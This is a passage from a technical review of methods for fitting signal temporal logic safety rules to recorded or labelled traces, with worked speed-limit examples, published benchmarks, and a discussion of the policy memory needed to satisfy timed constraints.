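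A tight valuation, by contrast, has a robustness close to 0, so a new recording can easily violate it. Suppose an engineer fits the template "always (speed ≤ p)" to 99 rollouts of a policy. The tight value of p is the highest speed in any of them. A hundredth rollout from the same source is as likely as any other to contain the highest speed, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of violating the rule. With more parameters the chance can be higher, since a different rollout may determine each one. It seems best to estimate the tight value first and then add an explicit margin that others can question, rather than let the search range determine the margin.

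### Computing the validity domain exactly

Asarin and colleagues compute the whole validity domain by turning the template into a statement about real numbers:

1. Join neighbouring samples with straight lines. On each segment, x < p becomes a linear inequality in the time t and the parameter p.
2. Translate "eventually[0,s] φ" into "there is a time t′ between t and t + s at which φ holds", and "always" into the same statement with "for all times".
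3. Eliminate t′ by finding an equivalent condition that doesn't mention it. After the last elimination, setting t = 0 leaves linear inequalities in the parameters alone.

Their example signal rises from 0 to 4 at t = 2, falls to 0 at t = 4, rises to 2 at t = 5 and falls to 0 at t = 6, where the recording ends. With the threshold set to 2, the template is

eventually[0,s] always[0,h] (x < 2)

The signal is below 2 before t = 1, between t = 3 and t = 5, and after t = 5. To use the middle stretch, the hold period must start at some t′ with 3 < t′ and t′ ≤ s, and it must end in time, so t′ < 5 − h. Such a t′ exists exactly if the lower bound 3 is below both upper bounds, which means s > 3 and h < 2. The other two stretches work in the same way, and the domain is

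h < 1, or (s > 3 and h < 2), or s > 5.

The last case permits any hold time only because the recording stops at t = 6 and the method cuts off the hold period there. The elimination program outputs seven overlapping cases for this domain, although three are enough.

This bulk is the main problem. Each elimination pairs every lower bound on t′ with every upper bound, so n inequalities can turn into about n²/4. In the worst case, each nested temporal operator squares the size of the description. Starting from k samples, the size grows to k², then k⁴, then k⁸, and in general to k^(2^m) for m nested operators. The stabilisation template from the previous section,

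always ( x ≥ p → eventually[0,s] always[0,h] (x < p) )

has three of them. The bound is therefore k⁸, or about 17 million for 8 samples and about 10²⁴ for 1,024. Asarin and colleagues measured the following computing times in seconds, with a limit of 10 minutes:

| Samples | always[0,h] (x < p) | eventually[0,s] always[0,h] (x < p) | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 83.79 |
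| 32 | 0.26 | 19.07 | timed out |
| 64 | 4.16 | 341.95 | timed out |
| 128 | 68.29 | timed out | timed out |
| 256 | 386.72 | timed out | timed out |

For the full template, the description had 4,219 inequalities at 8 samples and 37,709 at 16. These counts are far below the worst case, but doubling the samples still made the description nine times as long and the computing time 28 times as long. The implementation used Redlog, a general-purpose program, without tuning, so a specialised program would probably do better.

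Thinning out the samples is a poor remedy. Cutting the original signal from 1,024 samples to 16 loses much of its shape, so the method gives an exact answer for a different signal. If a spike falls between two of the remaining samples, the resulting rule may forbid behaviour that the full recording contains. The exact method does have one advantage over what follows, since it doesn't need the template to be monotonic.

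### Searching for the boundary

The second method of Asarin and colleagues uses only yes-or-no checks. It inserts one valuation into the template and checks whether the trace satisfies the resulting formula. Polarity (whether raising a parameter makes the formula easier or harder to satisfy) is then used to infer results for other valuations.

Take the speed trace 2, 3, 5, 6, 4, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2 and the template "always (speed > p → eventually[0,s] (speed ≤ p))", with p and s both between 0 and 8. The trace satisfies the formula at p = 4 and s = 2, so it also satisfies it wherever p is at least 4 and s is at least 2. It violates the formula at p = 4 and s = 1, which rules out all points where p is at most 4 and s is at most 1. These two checks classify 44 percent of the parameter square. The boundary between satisfying and violating points must lie in the unclassified region, so the size of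 that region limits the error, and the algorithm chooses its next checks to shrink it most.

Asarin and colleagues ran this search on all 1,024 samples for the full stabilisation template with three parameters, whereas the exact method had failed at 32 samples. The time per check grows only in proportion to the length of the recording, but the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If the engineer wants each parameter to within a thousandth of its range, the boundary for two parameters is a curve that passes through at most about 2,000 of the million cells in the grid. For three parameters, it is a surface that can pass through about three million of a billion cells. The search needs far fewer checks when the boundary has few corners.

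ParetoLib, a software library from the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, performs this kind of search. It works with any external program that can check whether a given point is in the domain, so users can combine it with different STL checkers. Its developers compared it with exact computation on a formula that contains an integral. For a signal with 1,000 segments, the exact computation had not finished after an hour, while the search mapped more than 99 percent of the domain in 76 seconds. Newer versions also accept templates that are not monotonic, but for these they rely on statistical estimates for each cell of the parameter space.

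Even a perfectly mapped boundary describes only the recorded traces, not everything the policy might do. Hoxha and colleagues observe that the boundary for all the traces a system can produce is also a Pareto front, but that tests can establish only one side of it. One violating trace is enough to rule out a valuation for the system, but a valuation that every recorded trace satisfies may fail on the next one, so some methods also search a simulator for counterexamples.

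### Tightening one parameter at a time

An engineer who needs a single rule doesn't have to map the boundary. Jin and colleagues give a much cheaper algorithm for monotonic templates. The user supplies a range for each parameter, a tolerance δ and an order of priority. If all parameters have positive polarity, the steps are:

1. Check the loosest valuation, with every parameter at its maximum. If the data violate it, no valuation in the range fits, and the algorithm stops.
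2. Check the strictest valuation. If the data satisfy it, the range is too narrow to guarantee a tight result, and the algorithm returns a warning.
3. Start from the loosest valuation and take the first parameter in the order. Try the midpoint of its interval while the other parameters stay fixed. If the data satisfy the formula there, continue with the lower half, and otherwise with the upper half.
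4. Stop when the interval is no longer than δ. Keep its upper end, which the data satisfy.
5. Do the same for the next parameter, until none is left.

One pass is enough. Tightening a later parameter makes the formula stricter, so a parameter that could not go any lower before still cannot.

On the speed trace, the two possible orders lead to the two ends of the staircase from the previous section. The table shows each check, with ranges from 0 to 8 and δ = 0.5. "Yes" means the trace satisfies the formula at that value.

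| Order | First search | Second search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, then s | with s = 8, try p = 4 (yes), 2 (yes), 1 (no), 1.5 (no) | with p = 2, try s = 4 (no), 6 (yes), 5 (yes), 4.5 (no) | p = 2, s = 5 |
| s, then p | with p = 8, try s = 4 (yes), 2 (yes), 1 (yes), 0.5 (yes) | with s = 0.5, try p = 4 (no), 6 (yes), 5 (no), 5.5 (no) | p = 6, s = 0.5 |

The samples are one step apart, so a deadline of 0.5 has the same effect as 0. The first order gives a rule about how long the car may stay above a low speed, and the second gives a plain speed limit.

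The order can matter just as much in a realistic model. Jin and colleagues fitted the rule "the vehicle cannot reach 100 mph within τ seconds while the engine stays below π rpm" to simulations of an automatic transmission. One order gave 12.2 seconds and 4,997 rpm, which describes hard acceleration, and the other gave 49.9 seconds and 3,682 rpm, which describes gentle driving.

Halving an interval ten times reduces it to about a thousandth of its length, so each parameter takes about ten checks at that precision. Three parameters need about 30 checks, plus two for the corners, while a full grid would need a billion. The search needs far fewer checks because it finds only one point on the boundary, which doesn't show the trade-offs elsewhere.

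### A score that peaks at the boundary

Binary search needs a monotonic template. For other templates, Jin and colleagues suggest minimising the absolute value of the robustness, which is 0 at the boundary, and then checking whether the result is valid and tight. Jha and colleagues object that the absolute value has a kink at the boundary, which is a problem for optimisers that follow the slope. They also object that a result close to the boundary may be on the wrong side of it. In the turn example, α = 7.99 gives an absolute robustness of only 0.01, yet the recorded trace violates the rule.

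TeLEx replaces the robustness r of each comparison with the score

P(r) = 1 / (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

where β is at least 1 and sets the sharpness of the peak. The score is negative when the trace violates the comparison, rises steeply just inside the boundary, and then falls towards 0. For a sample with speed 8 and the comparison speed ≤ α, β = 10 gives:

| α | Robustness | TeLEx score |
|---|---|---|
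| 7.99 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.24 | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 992 | 0.001 |

The peak leaves a margin of about 0.24 from the boundary for β = 10 and 0.15 for β = 20, in the signal's units. Changing those units from metres to centimetres therefore changes how tight the peak is relative to the data.

For unknown time bounds, the score includes a factor that grows as the rule becomes stricter, either because an "always" interval lengthens or because an "eventually" interval shortens. A coefficient γ controls how strongly this factor counts. TeLEx therefore needs no order of priority, because β and γ serve that purpose. An engineer will probably find a γ of 0.01 harder to interpret than "minimise the deadline first".

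Taken literally, the definition also has a weakness with "eventually", which takes the highest score in its window. The recorded speeds in the turn include 10 as well as 8, so α = 10.24 also scores 2.24. The sample at speed 10 is just below that threshold, and its high score masks the lower score of the sample at speed 8. The fitted formula's ordinary robustness would reveal the problem, because it is 2.24 and a tight fit would have about 0.24. Jha and colleagues report this robustness for their fits to driving data, and it was never above 0.005.

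To test how well the method scales, they fitted an upper and a lower bound to the signal t·sin(t²) in each of up to 12 one-second windows, for up to 24 parameters in all. An optimiser that used the slope of the score was 30 to 100 times as fast as one that did not, and the slower one failed to finish within an hour with more than 18 parameters. However, every parameter in this template has a fixed polarity, so binary search could fit all 24 in about 240 checks, and reading off the highest and lowest value in each window would give the exact answer. The experiment shows that a smooth score speeds up a general optimiser, but not whether such templates need one.

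The driving data came from a 221-second recording of a car on a main road in California, with 13,205 samples. TeLEx took 8.64 seconds to find that whenever the steering angle was at least 0.2 in either direction, the speed was at most 22.01. Two other rules limit the torque the driver applies against a turn, to 1.06 for turns in one direction and 1.25 for turns in the other. There is no obvious reason for a safe limit to differ between left and right, so the gap probably reflects which turns happened to occur in the recording. If so, it gives a rough idea of how far off such estimates can be.

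Researchers still use TeLEx. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) applies it to 20 trajectories of 24 steps each that pass an obstacle in a corridor, ten on each side. The user has to supply the templates and a range for each parameter. The first template bounds only the x coordinate, the second bounds x and y, and the third uses two boxes with a fitted time for switching between them. Any box that contains paths on both sides of an obstacle also contains the obstacle, so a rule fitted from the second template would allow a robot to drive into the obstacle, however tight the fit.

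*Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) describes another gradient-based tool, stlcg. It represents robustness as a computation graph, the structure that machine-learning software uses to train neural networks, so the same software can fit the thresholds in a formula. At the time of the survey, stlcg could not fit time bounds.

### Long recordings

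*Efficient parametric identification for STL* (Bakhirkin, Ferrere and Maler, 2018) presents an algorithm that works through the formula from the inside out. For every moment in the recording, it computes the set of parameter values under which the recording satisfies the current part of the formula from that moment on. This avoids both general-purpose elimination and search.

The speed template with s = 1 shows how this works. Because the window includes the present moment, the template means the same as "always eventually[0,1] (speed ≤ p)". The comparison holds at time t if p is at least speed(t). "Eventually" holds if either of two neighbouring samples complies, so p must be at least the lower of the two. For t = 0 to 9, these lower values are 2, 3, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 3, 2, 2. "Always" holds if p is at least the largest of them, so the valid values are p ≥ 5. The algorithm finds the whole domain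 without trying any value of p.

With several parameters, each set is a union of boxes, which the program stores as a list of corners. The conference slides for *Efficient Parametric Identification for STL*, by Ferrère, Maler and Bakhirkin, report run times of about 4 seconds for simple formulas on a million samples and up to 44 seconds for harder ones. One formula timed out on a signal built from sine waves but took 8.1 seconds on a square wave. The difference comes from the length of the lists. For "eventually (x ≤ p₁ and x ≥ p₂)", every distinct value of the signal adds a corner. A noisy sensor rarely repeats a value exactly, so the list can become as long as the recording.

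These times cannot be compared with those of the exact method, because the algorithm in the talk handles only magnitude parameters. *Towards Fast Parametric Identification for STL* (2018) explains why timing parameters are harder. An unknown deadline s creates conditions on the sum t + s, so the set of valid values changes continuously with time, and boxes can no longer describe it. If rollouts are sampled in steps and the template has only one timing parameter, the engineer can work around this by running the algorithm once for each possible deadline, since a deadline can only be a whole number of steps. On the speed trace, six runs with s = 0 to 5 would find all five corners of the staircase.

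### Noise and outliers

All the methods that require every recording to satisfy the formula let a single bad sample change the result. Suppose the speedometer glitches at t = 5 and records 9 instead of 3. The trace is now 2, 3, 5, 6, 4, 9, 2, 4, 3, 2, and the tight rules change as follows:

| Smallest deadline s | Threshold p before | Threshold p after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
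| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |

The plain speed limit in the first row rises by half. The rules with deadlines of 1 and 2 don't change, because the glitch ends within one step. A template that tolerates short excursions therefore also tolerates isolated errors, which is a good reason to prefer it when the sensors are unreliable. It doesn't protect against a sensor that is stuck at a high value.

More data make the problem worse, because the tight limit keeps rising even when the behaviour doesn't change. If a car drives at exactly 4 and the sensor adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 1,000 readings will be about 4.32 on average, and the highest of a million about 4.49. Filtering the signal before fitting helps, but it also flattens real peaks.

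Another remedy is to let a small share of the recordings violate the rule. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) summarises a method for linear temporal logic that looks for a formula that agrees with most, but not necessarily all, of the labelled examples. For a PSTL template with one open parameter, this is easy. The engineer computes the tight value for each trace, sorts the values and picks the one that covers, say, 99 percent of the traces. With two open parameters, it is less clear which traces to drop. The trace with the glitch is an outlier if the engineer wants a speed limit, but ordinary if the engineer wants a rule with a deadline of 2.

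The survey by Bartocci and colleagues describes an approach that learns the form of the formula as well as its parameters. It searches for a rule that classifies few traces as anomalies, separates them clearly from the rest, and doesn't fit the normal traces too loosely. This works if anomalies are rare and differ in kind from normal behaviour. But an emergency stop is also rare and unlike ordinary driving, so the method could easily classify it as an anomaly and produce a rule that forbids it. The recordings alone don't show whether an unusual trace is a fault or a manoeuvre that prevented an accident, so someone has to label it.

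## Estimating parameters from labelled, ranked or demonstrated behaviour

When some traces are labelled unsafe, an engineer can also detect that a formula is too loose. The formula acts as a classifier, accepting the traces that satisfy it and rejecting the others, and its parameters set the boundary between the two groups. A valuation makes no errors if it lies in the validity domain of every safe trace and of no unsafe trace. In real data, often no such valuation exists, so the engineer needs a way to score imperfect ones.

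### Counting errors and measuring margins

The balanced misclassification rate is the average of two shares:

E = ½ × (share of safe traces that the formula rejects + share of unsafe traces that it accepts)

Averaging over the classes matters because unsafe traces are usually rare. With 990 safe and 10 unsafe traces, a formula that accepts everything is right 99 percent of the time, but its balanced error rate is 50 percent, the same as random guessing. The imbalance is milder in *An Efficient Formula Synthesis Method with Past Signal Temporal Logic* (Ergurtuna and Aydin Gol, 2019), which looks for a formula that flags the moments when wind disturbs a simulated aircraft. The formula it found was right at 97.46 percent of 3,000 time points, but it missed 58 of the 477 disturbed points and raised 18 false alarms at the other 2,523, so its balanced error rate was 6.4 percent.

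The four speed recordings below show how the scores behave. The template is again "always (speed > p → eventually[0,s] (speed ≤ p))", and the last three columns give the smallest threshold p at which each recording satisfies the template.

| Trace | Speeds | Label | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3, 6, 3, 3, 3 | safe | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| L | 3, 4, 4, 3, 3 | safe | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| M | 3, 5, 5, 5, 3 | unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
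| N | 3, 6, 6, 6, 3 | unsafe | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A plain speed limit (s = 0) cannot separate the classes, because the safe trace K peaks at 6 and the unsafe trace M peaks at 5. The best thresholds, from 4 to just under 5, reject K and classify the other three traces correctly, for an error rate of 0.25. The same thresholds make no errors with a deadline of 1, and any threshold from 3 to just under 5 makes none with a deadline of 2.

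The misclassification rate cannot rank these error-free rules, but scores based on robustness can. For this template, the robustness of a trace is p minus its entry in the table. One such score is the worst-case margin, the smallest amount by which any trace is on the correct side (negative if a trace is on the wrong side). Another comes from Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017), in *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data*:

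G = (mean robustness of safe traces − mean robustness of unsafe traces) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

For s = 1, the safe entries 3 and 4 average 3.5 and the unsafe entries 5 and 6 average 5.5. Both standard deviations are 0.5, so G = 2 / 1 = 2.

| Deadline s | Lowest misclassification rate | Largest worst-case margin | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.5, at p = 5.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5, at p = 4.5 | 2 |
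| 2 | 0 | 1, at p = 4 | 5 |

Both margin scores favour s = 2, but neither can replace the error count. The worst-case margin depends only on the worst traces. For s = 0 it is largest at p = 5.5, where the formula rejects K and accepts M, so the misclassification rate rises from 0.25 to 0.5. G doesn't depend on p here, because raising p raises all four robustness values by the same amount. Nenzi and colleagues therefore shift the thresholds afterwards, until the average robustness is positive for safe traces and negative for unsafe ones. When s = 1, setting p to 3.6 meets this condition, but the formula still rejects L.

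### A perfect score with the wrong limit

Suppose the true rule for these recordings is p = 4 and s = 2. An engineer who chooses p = 4.9 gets every label right, but the resulting rule lets a car drive at 4.8 indefinitely. No recorded trace falls between the two thresholds, so both fit the labels equally well. Statisticians call such a parameter unidentifiable. More traces like K and N would not narrow the gap, and a policy trained to go fast will probably end up between the two thresholds.

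Traces that differ in only one respect can settle the question:

- The trace 3, 5.5, 5.5, 3, 3 tests the deadline. Every remaining rule with s = 1 rejects it and every remaining rule with s = 2 accepts it, whatever the threshold.
- If the expert calls that trace safe, the trace 3, 4, 4, 4, 3 tests the threshold. A safe label means that p is at least 4, and an unsafe label means that it is below 4.

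Each further trace at the midpoint of the gap halves it, so three more would narrow it from 1 to 0.125. Producing these traces may be dangerous outside a simulator, and experts probably find cases near the boundary the hardest to label.

Without new traces, the engineer has to choose a value within the gap. The midpoint maximises the worst-case margin, but choosing it treats a false alarm and a missed violation as equally bad. If a missed violation is much worse, the strict end of the gap is the better choice.

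Another option is to keep every rule that fits. In *Data-Driven Model Discrimination of Switched Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Inference*, Jin, Baharisangari and colleagues (2023) infer linear temporal logic specifications that are guaranteed to include the true one, pair them with models of the system, and discard the pairs that new observations contradict. In the speed example, a policy that satisfies both (p = 4, s = 1) and (p = 3, s = 2) satisfies every rule that fits the labels. It is therefore safe whichever of those rules is true, but it drives more slowly than the true rule requires.

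### Uncertain measurements

Measurement error makes the gap between desired and undesired behaviour narrower than it looks. Baharisangari, Gaglione and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, replace each sample with a range of possible values and look for a formula that classifies every trace within those ranges correctly. In one of their examples, the desired behaviour has a value between 4 and 9, the undesired behaviour has a value between 1 and 6, and the rule is x > c. The lowest desired value falls short of the threshold by c − 4, and the highest undesired value exceeds it by 6 − c. The ranges overlap by 2, so the best possible worst-case margin is −1, at c = 5.

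In the speed example, an error of up to 0.5 per sample can shift each entry in the table by up to 0.5. The worst-case margin then falls from 0.5 to 0 for s = 1 and from 1 to 0.5 for s = 2.

Baharisangari and colleagues compared their method, which works with the ranges directly, with fitting formulas to 200 random traces from each set of ranges. On ten small datasets, with at most three sets of ranges per class and ten time steps, their method took at most a hundredth of the time. They also applied it to a simulated robot arm that pushes a ball, using ranges from policies trained by reinforcement learning. For a strategy that stops the ball with the upper arm, the best worst-case margin was −0.35 m/s, so even the best formula within the size limit was wrong for some traces within the ranges.

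### Fitting a given template to labels

The binary search from the previous section needs every trace to satisfy the formula, so it cannot handle conflicting labels. Ergurtuna and Aydin Gol adapt the idea to allow some errors. Their input is a template with parameters of known polarity, a dataset with a label at every time point, and a limit on false alarms. For two parameters, the search starts with one at its loosest value and the other at its strictest. If the formula raises too many false alarms, the search tightens the first parameter by one step. Otherwise, it records the result and loosens the second. The search outputs the valuation that detects the most disturbances within the limit.

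This search evaluates about m₁ + m₂ points instead of m₁ × m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of steps in the two ranges. With more than two parameters, it has to run once for every combination of the other parameters' values. For one template with four parameters, it needed 4,721 evaluations instead of the 61,440 a full grid needs. For a safety rule, the engineer could limit the number of accepted unsafe traces in the same way.

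Gradient descent doesn't need polarity. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) introduced STLCG, the gradient-based fitting tool from the previous section. For labelled traces, one could minimise the sum of max(0, m − ρ) over the safe traces and max(0, m + ρ) over the unsafe ones. This sum is zero when ρ is at least m for every safe trace and at most −m for every unsafe one. At each step, the software computes how the sum changes with each parameter and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The output is a single valuation, which may be only a local optimum.

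STLCG could not fit time bounds because they determined the size of its internal memory. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, replace the sharp edges of a time window with gradual ones. Sample i gets the weight

max( σ(c(i − aT)) − σ(c(i − bT)) − ε, 0 )

where T is the length of the trace, a and b are the start and end of the window as fractions of T, and ε is a small tolerance. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and c controls how steeply. Moving a or b slightly now changes the score slightly, so gradient descent can adjust them. The software increases c during the search until the window is almost sharp.

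Kapoor and colleagues tested this on noisy 20-step signals that were close to 1 between 23 and 59 percent of their length and close to 0 elsewhere. The task was to find the longest window in which all the signals stay positive, so the data contained no negative examples. After 5,000 gradient steps of about 122 microseconds each, the search found the correct window to within the noise. But trying every window would almost certainly have been faster, because a 20-step signal has only 190 windows with whole-number bounds, and the same software evaluated 90,000 windows for one signal in under 2 milliseconds. Gradient descent should be more useful when a formula has many parameters or when the same optimiser also trains a neural network.

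STLCG++ processes all time steps at once, which cut computing time on a graphics processor by about 85 to 95 percent compared with STLCG, but it needs more memory. For the "until" operator, memory use grows with the cube of the trace length, so a single trace of 512 samples needs an array of more than 130 million numbers.

The 2016 paper *Logic-based Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data* describes logical clustering, which can reduce the labelling work. The method takes unlabelled traces and a monotonic template, and represents each trace by the boundary of its validity domain. An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups traces with similar boundaries, and the method outputs a formula for each group. In the speed example, the thresholds for s = 2 are 3, 3, 5 and 6, which puts the safe traces K and L together. The thresholds for s = 0 are 6, 4, 5 and 6, which pairs K with the unsafe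 trace N. An expert can label whole groups instead of single traces, but the groups reflect safety only if the template and the chosen part of the boundary do.

### Searching for the template as well

ROGE, the method of Nenzi and colleagues, needs only labelled traces and ranges for the parameters. It searches for the form of the formula by imitating evolution:

1. Start with a population of short templates, such as "eventually (x > k)", and some random ones.
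2. Fit each template's parameters by Bayesian optimisation. This builds a statistical model of the score G from the values tried so far, and next tries a value where the model predicts a high score or is very uncertain.
3. Select the best templates, and create new ones by swapping parts between two of them or, less often, by changing a part at random.
4. Fit the new templates, keep the best of the old and new ones, and repeat.

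The main test used 2,000 synthetic ship tracks of 61 samples each, half normal and half anomalous. In tenfold cross-validation, which always tests a formula on data not used to fit it, ROGE made no errors. One of its formulas, with x₁ and x₂ as the ship's coordinates, was

(x₂ > 22.46) until[49,287] (x₁ ≤ 31.65)

Some of the anomalous ships cross the x₂ line too early and the others never reach the x₁ line, so this one formula detects both kinds.

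The comparison method builds a decision tree from the same labelled traces. It picks a simple formula that splits the traces as cleanly as possible, then repeats this on each part. As Baharisangari and colleagues explain for their own version, the tree corresponds to a single STL formula, in which the conditions along each path to a "safe" leaf are joined by "and", and the paths by "or". On the ship tracks, the tree method misclassified about 1 percent of the traces, but its formula had nine "always" and "eventually" parts, which makes it much harder for an engineer to review.

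Noisy medical data were harder to classify. Nenzi and colleagues used 288 recordings of a ventilated patient's breathing, half of which showed attempts to inhale that failed to trigger the ventilator. ROGE misclassified 17 percent and the tree method 23 percent. All the recordings seem to come from one patient, so these error rates are weak evidence of how the formulas would perform on another.

Ergurtuna and Aydin Gol instead try every template up to a chosen size, which takes a lot of computation. Their four signals give eight templates with a single comparison, since each signal can be above or below a parameter. They use three operators that take one subformula and three that take two, so there are 3 × 8 + 3 × 8 × 8 = 216 templates with one operator. There are 11,016 templates with two operators, counting those that differ only in the order of their parts, and each needs its own parameter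 search. Their aircraft formula took almost an hour to find, and they measured its accuracy on the same five simulated flights they had used to fit it.

Choosing among so many templates makes overfitting likely. A template that gave random verdicts would match four labels with a probability of 1 in 16, so about 690 of 11,016 such templates would classify four traces perfectly. With 20 labelled traces, the expected number falls to about 0.01. Real templates don't give random verdicts, but their parameters are also fitted to the data, so the risk of overfitting is probably greater than this estimate suggests.

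A decision tree can classify the four speed recordings perfectly and still learn the wrong property. The first split might be "always (speed ≤ 4.5)", which accepts L. The second could be "the speed at t = 3 is at most 4", which accepts K and rejects M and N. This tree rejects the trace 3, 3, 3, 6, 3, which has the same brief spike as K but two steps later, because it has learned when the spike occurred instead of how long it lasted.

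Some formula can almost always classify the training data perfectly. Baharisangari and colleagues prove that if each safe trace differs from each unsafe one at some time step, a formula exists that separates them without error. Their construction uses one comparison for every pair of a safe and an unsafe trace, or a million comparisons for the ship tracks, so it amounts to a list of the training data. The usual protections against this overfitting are a limit on formula size and a test on unseen traces. ROGE also subtracts a penalty for formula size, although the penalty as printed shrinks as the formula grows, presumably a misprint.

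### Preferences and rankings

People often find it easier to say which of two traces they prefer than to judge one trace alone. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, use such comparisons to fit weights. The thresholds and time bounds stay fixed, and a positive weight multiplies the robustness of each part of the formula:

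r(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = min( w₁ r(φ₁), w₂ r(φ₂) )

Suppose φ₁ limits speed and φ₂ requires a minimum distance. One trace has margins of 2 and 3, and another has margins of 3 and 2. Without weights, both score 2, the smaller margin. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the scores are 2 and 3, so the trace with the larger speed margin ranks higher. Comparisons determine weights only up to scale, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged. Karagulle and colleagues prove that it is therefore enough to search weights of at most 1.

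Eight participants compared 50 pairs of simulated drives in each of two scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. All the drives obeyed the traffic rules. With 70 percent of the pairs used for training, the best of 1,000 random sets of weights predicted 77.0 percent of the remaining choices at the stop sign and 91.4 percent at the crossing. Two standard preference models did about equally well at the stop sign and slightly worse at the crossing.

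The methods differed far more when one of the two drives broke the rules. In a test based on one participant, the weighted formula ranked the lawful drive higher in all 100 pairs, while the two standard models did so in 40 and 31. The formula's perfect result follows from its design, because a positive weight cannot make a negative robustness positive. Training on 50 pairs that included an unlawful drive raised the standard models to 87 and 100 percent, but did not guarantee that they would rank new pairs correctly.

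The same design prevents preferences from correcting a limit that is too loose. Fitting the thresholds, rather than the weights, to comparisons would not always help. For "always (speed ≤ p)", the difference in robustness between two traces is the difference between their top speeds, whatever the value of p. Comparisons therefore give no information about p, and someone would have to label at least one trace as only just acceptable. Comparisons can give some information about deadlines. Judging K safer than M contradicts the plain speed limit, which ranks M higher, and supports a rule with a deadline of 1 or 2.

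Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, replace random sampling with exact optimisation. Taking logarithms turns the product of a weight and a margin into a sum, which standard solvers can handle. Their method also accepts rankings, which are split into pairs. They used it to fit weights to the finishing orders of three Formula 1 races at Monza. For the 2025 race, the learned formula correctly ordered 85.3 percent of the pairs, including those with cars that did not finish.

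When they removed the clause about lap times, accuracy rose to 90.2 percent on the training races but fell to 64.74 percent on the 2025 test race. Random sampling with the same incomplete formula averaged 81.3 percent in training and 78.9 percent on the test race. This is only one test race, but it suggests that a stronger optimiser can produce worse results when the template lacks something important.

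### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a trace that someone produces to show how to do a task. Karagulle and colleagues suggest choosing the weights that give the demonstrations the highest total robustness. But if all the demonstrations satisfy the formula, raising a weight never lowers this total, so setting every weight to its upper bound is optimal unless the score also penalises large weights. They allow for such a penalty, but their experiments cover only preferences and rankings.

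Demonstrations also don't separate a person's preferences from the constraints the person obeys. Suppose a driver prefers to travel at speed v and knows of a limit p. The recordings show the smaller of the two. If the driver always travels at 5, the limit may be 5, or it may be 8 and the driver has no reason to go faster than 5. Fitting "always (speed ≤ p)" gives p = 5 in both cases, so a policy trained to save time would be needlessly slow in the second.

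Knowing the goal helps to separate the two explanations. Xu, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge*, choose among formulas that fit the data by how much they depart from prior expectations. They work with linear temporal logic and measure this departure as information gain. If every trace satisfies a formula with prior probability γ of being true, the gain is log(1/γ) divided by the length of the trace.

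One could apply this measure to demonstrations by predicting from the driver's goal how they would behave without a limit. If the goal alone would keep the driver at or below 5 on 90 percent of trips, log(1/γ) is only 0.11, and the recordings are weak evidence of a limit. If it would do so on 10 percent of trips, the value is 2.3. The calculation depends on an accurate model of the driver's goal. Changing the goal is a more direct test. If drivers who are late for an appointment still travel at 5, a limit becomes much more plausible. If they travel at 7 and an expert considers those trips safe, the limit is at least 7.

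## Giving the policy enough memory to satisfy a timed constraint

With the template and its parameter values fixed, the next task is to train a policy that satisfies the formula. The first section's rule requires a car to return to a speed of 4 or less within two steps of exceeding it. When the speed is 5, the car may have just crossed the limit and can hold its speed for one more step, or it may already have spent two samples at 5 and has to brake now. If the policy sees only the current speed, it gets the same observation in both cases and has to treat them alike.

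Randomizing the policy's actions helps only a little. If the policy brakes with probability q at every sample spent at 5, it breaks the rule whenever it fails to brake twice in a row, which happens with probability (1 − q)². Limiting violations to 1 percent of excursions requires q = 0.9. The average excursion then lasts only 1.1 samples, although the rule permits two.

The missing information also disturbs learning, because the Markov assumption from the first section no longer holds. Reinforcement learning estimates how good each action is in each state. If "hold at speed 5" is sometimes harmless and sometimes a violation, the estimate averages the two cases and shifts whenever the policy changes how often each occurs.

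When the whole task has a deadline, the right action also depends on how much time remains. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot at position 2 that must get beyond position 3 at some point before time T. One step before T, the robot has to head straight there, but at the start it may well go somewhere else first.

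### Storing recent history

The most direct repair, which Aksaray and colleagues use, is to let the policy see the last few states instead of only the current one. The formula determines how many it needs. The formula horizon is how far ahead a trace must be known to decide the formula at a given moment, and one computes it by adding up the upper time bounds of nested operators. In their patrol task, a robot must keep returning to two regions, A and B:

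always[0,12] ( eventually[0,2] A ∧ eventually[0,2] B )

The horizon is 12 + 2 = 14 steps, or 15 samples. But the outer "always" only requires the inner part to hold at each starting time, and three samples are enough to check each one. On a grid of 16 cells, where the robot can move in eight directions or stay put, there are 676 possible three-sample paths, compared with about 7 trillion 15-sample paths.

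This shortcut works only if an "always" or "eventually" encloses the whole formula. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, note that a general STL formula requires a history as long as its horizon. They also want policies to satisfy the formula when the signal arrives up to δ steps late, which makes the history δ steps longer. With nine possible moves, each step of tolerance can multiply the number of histories by nine.

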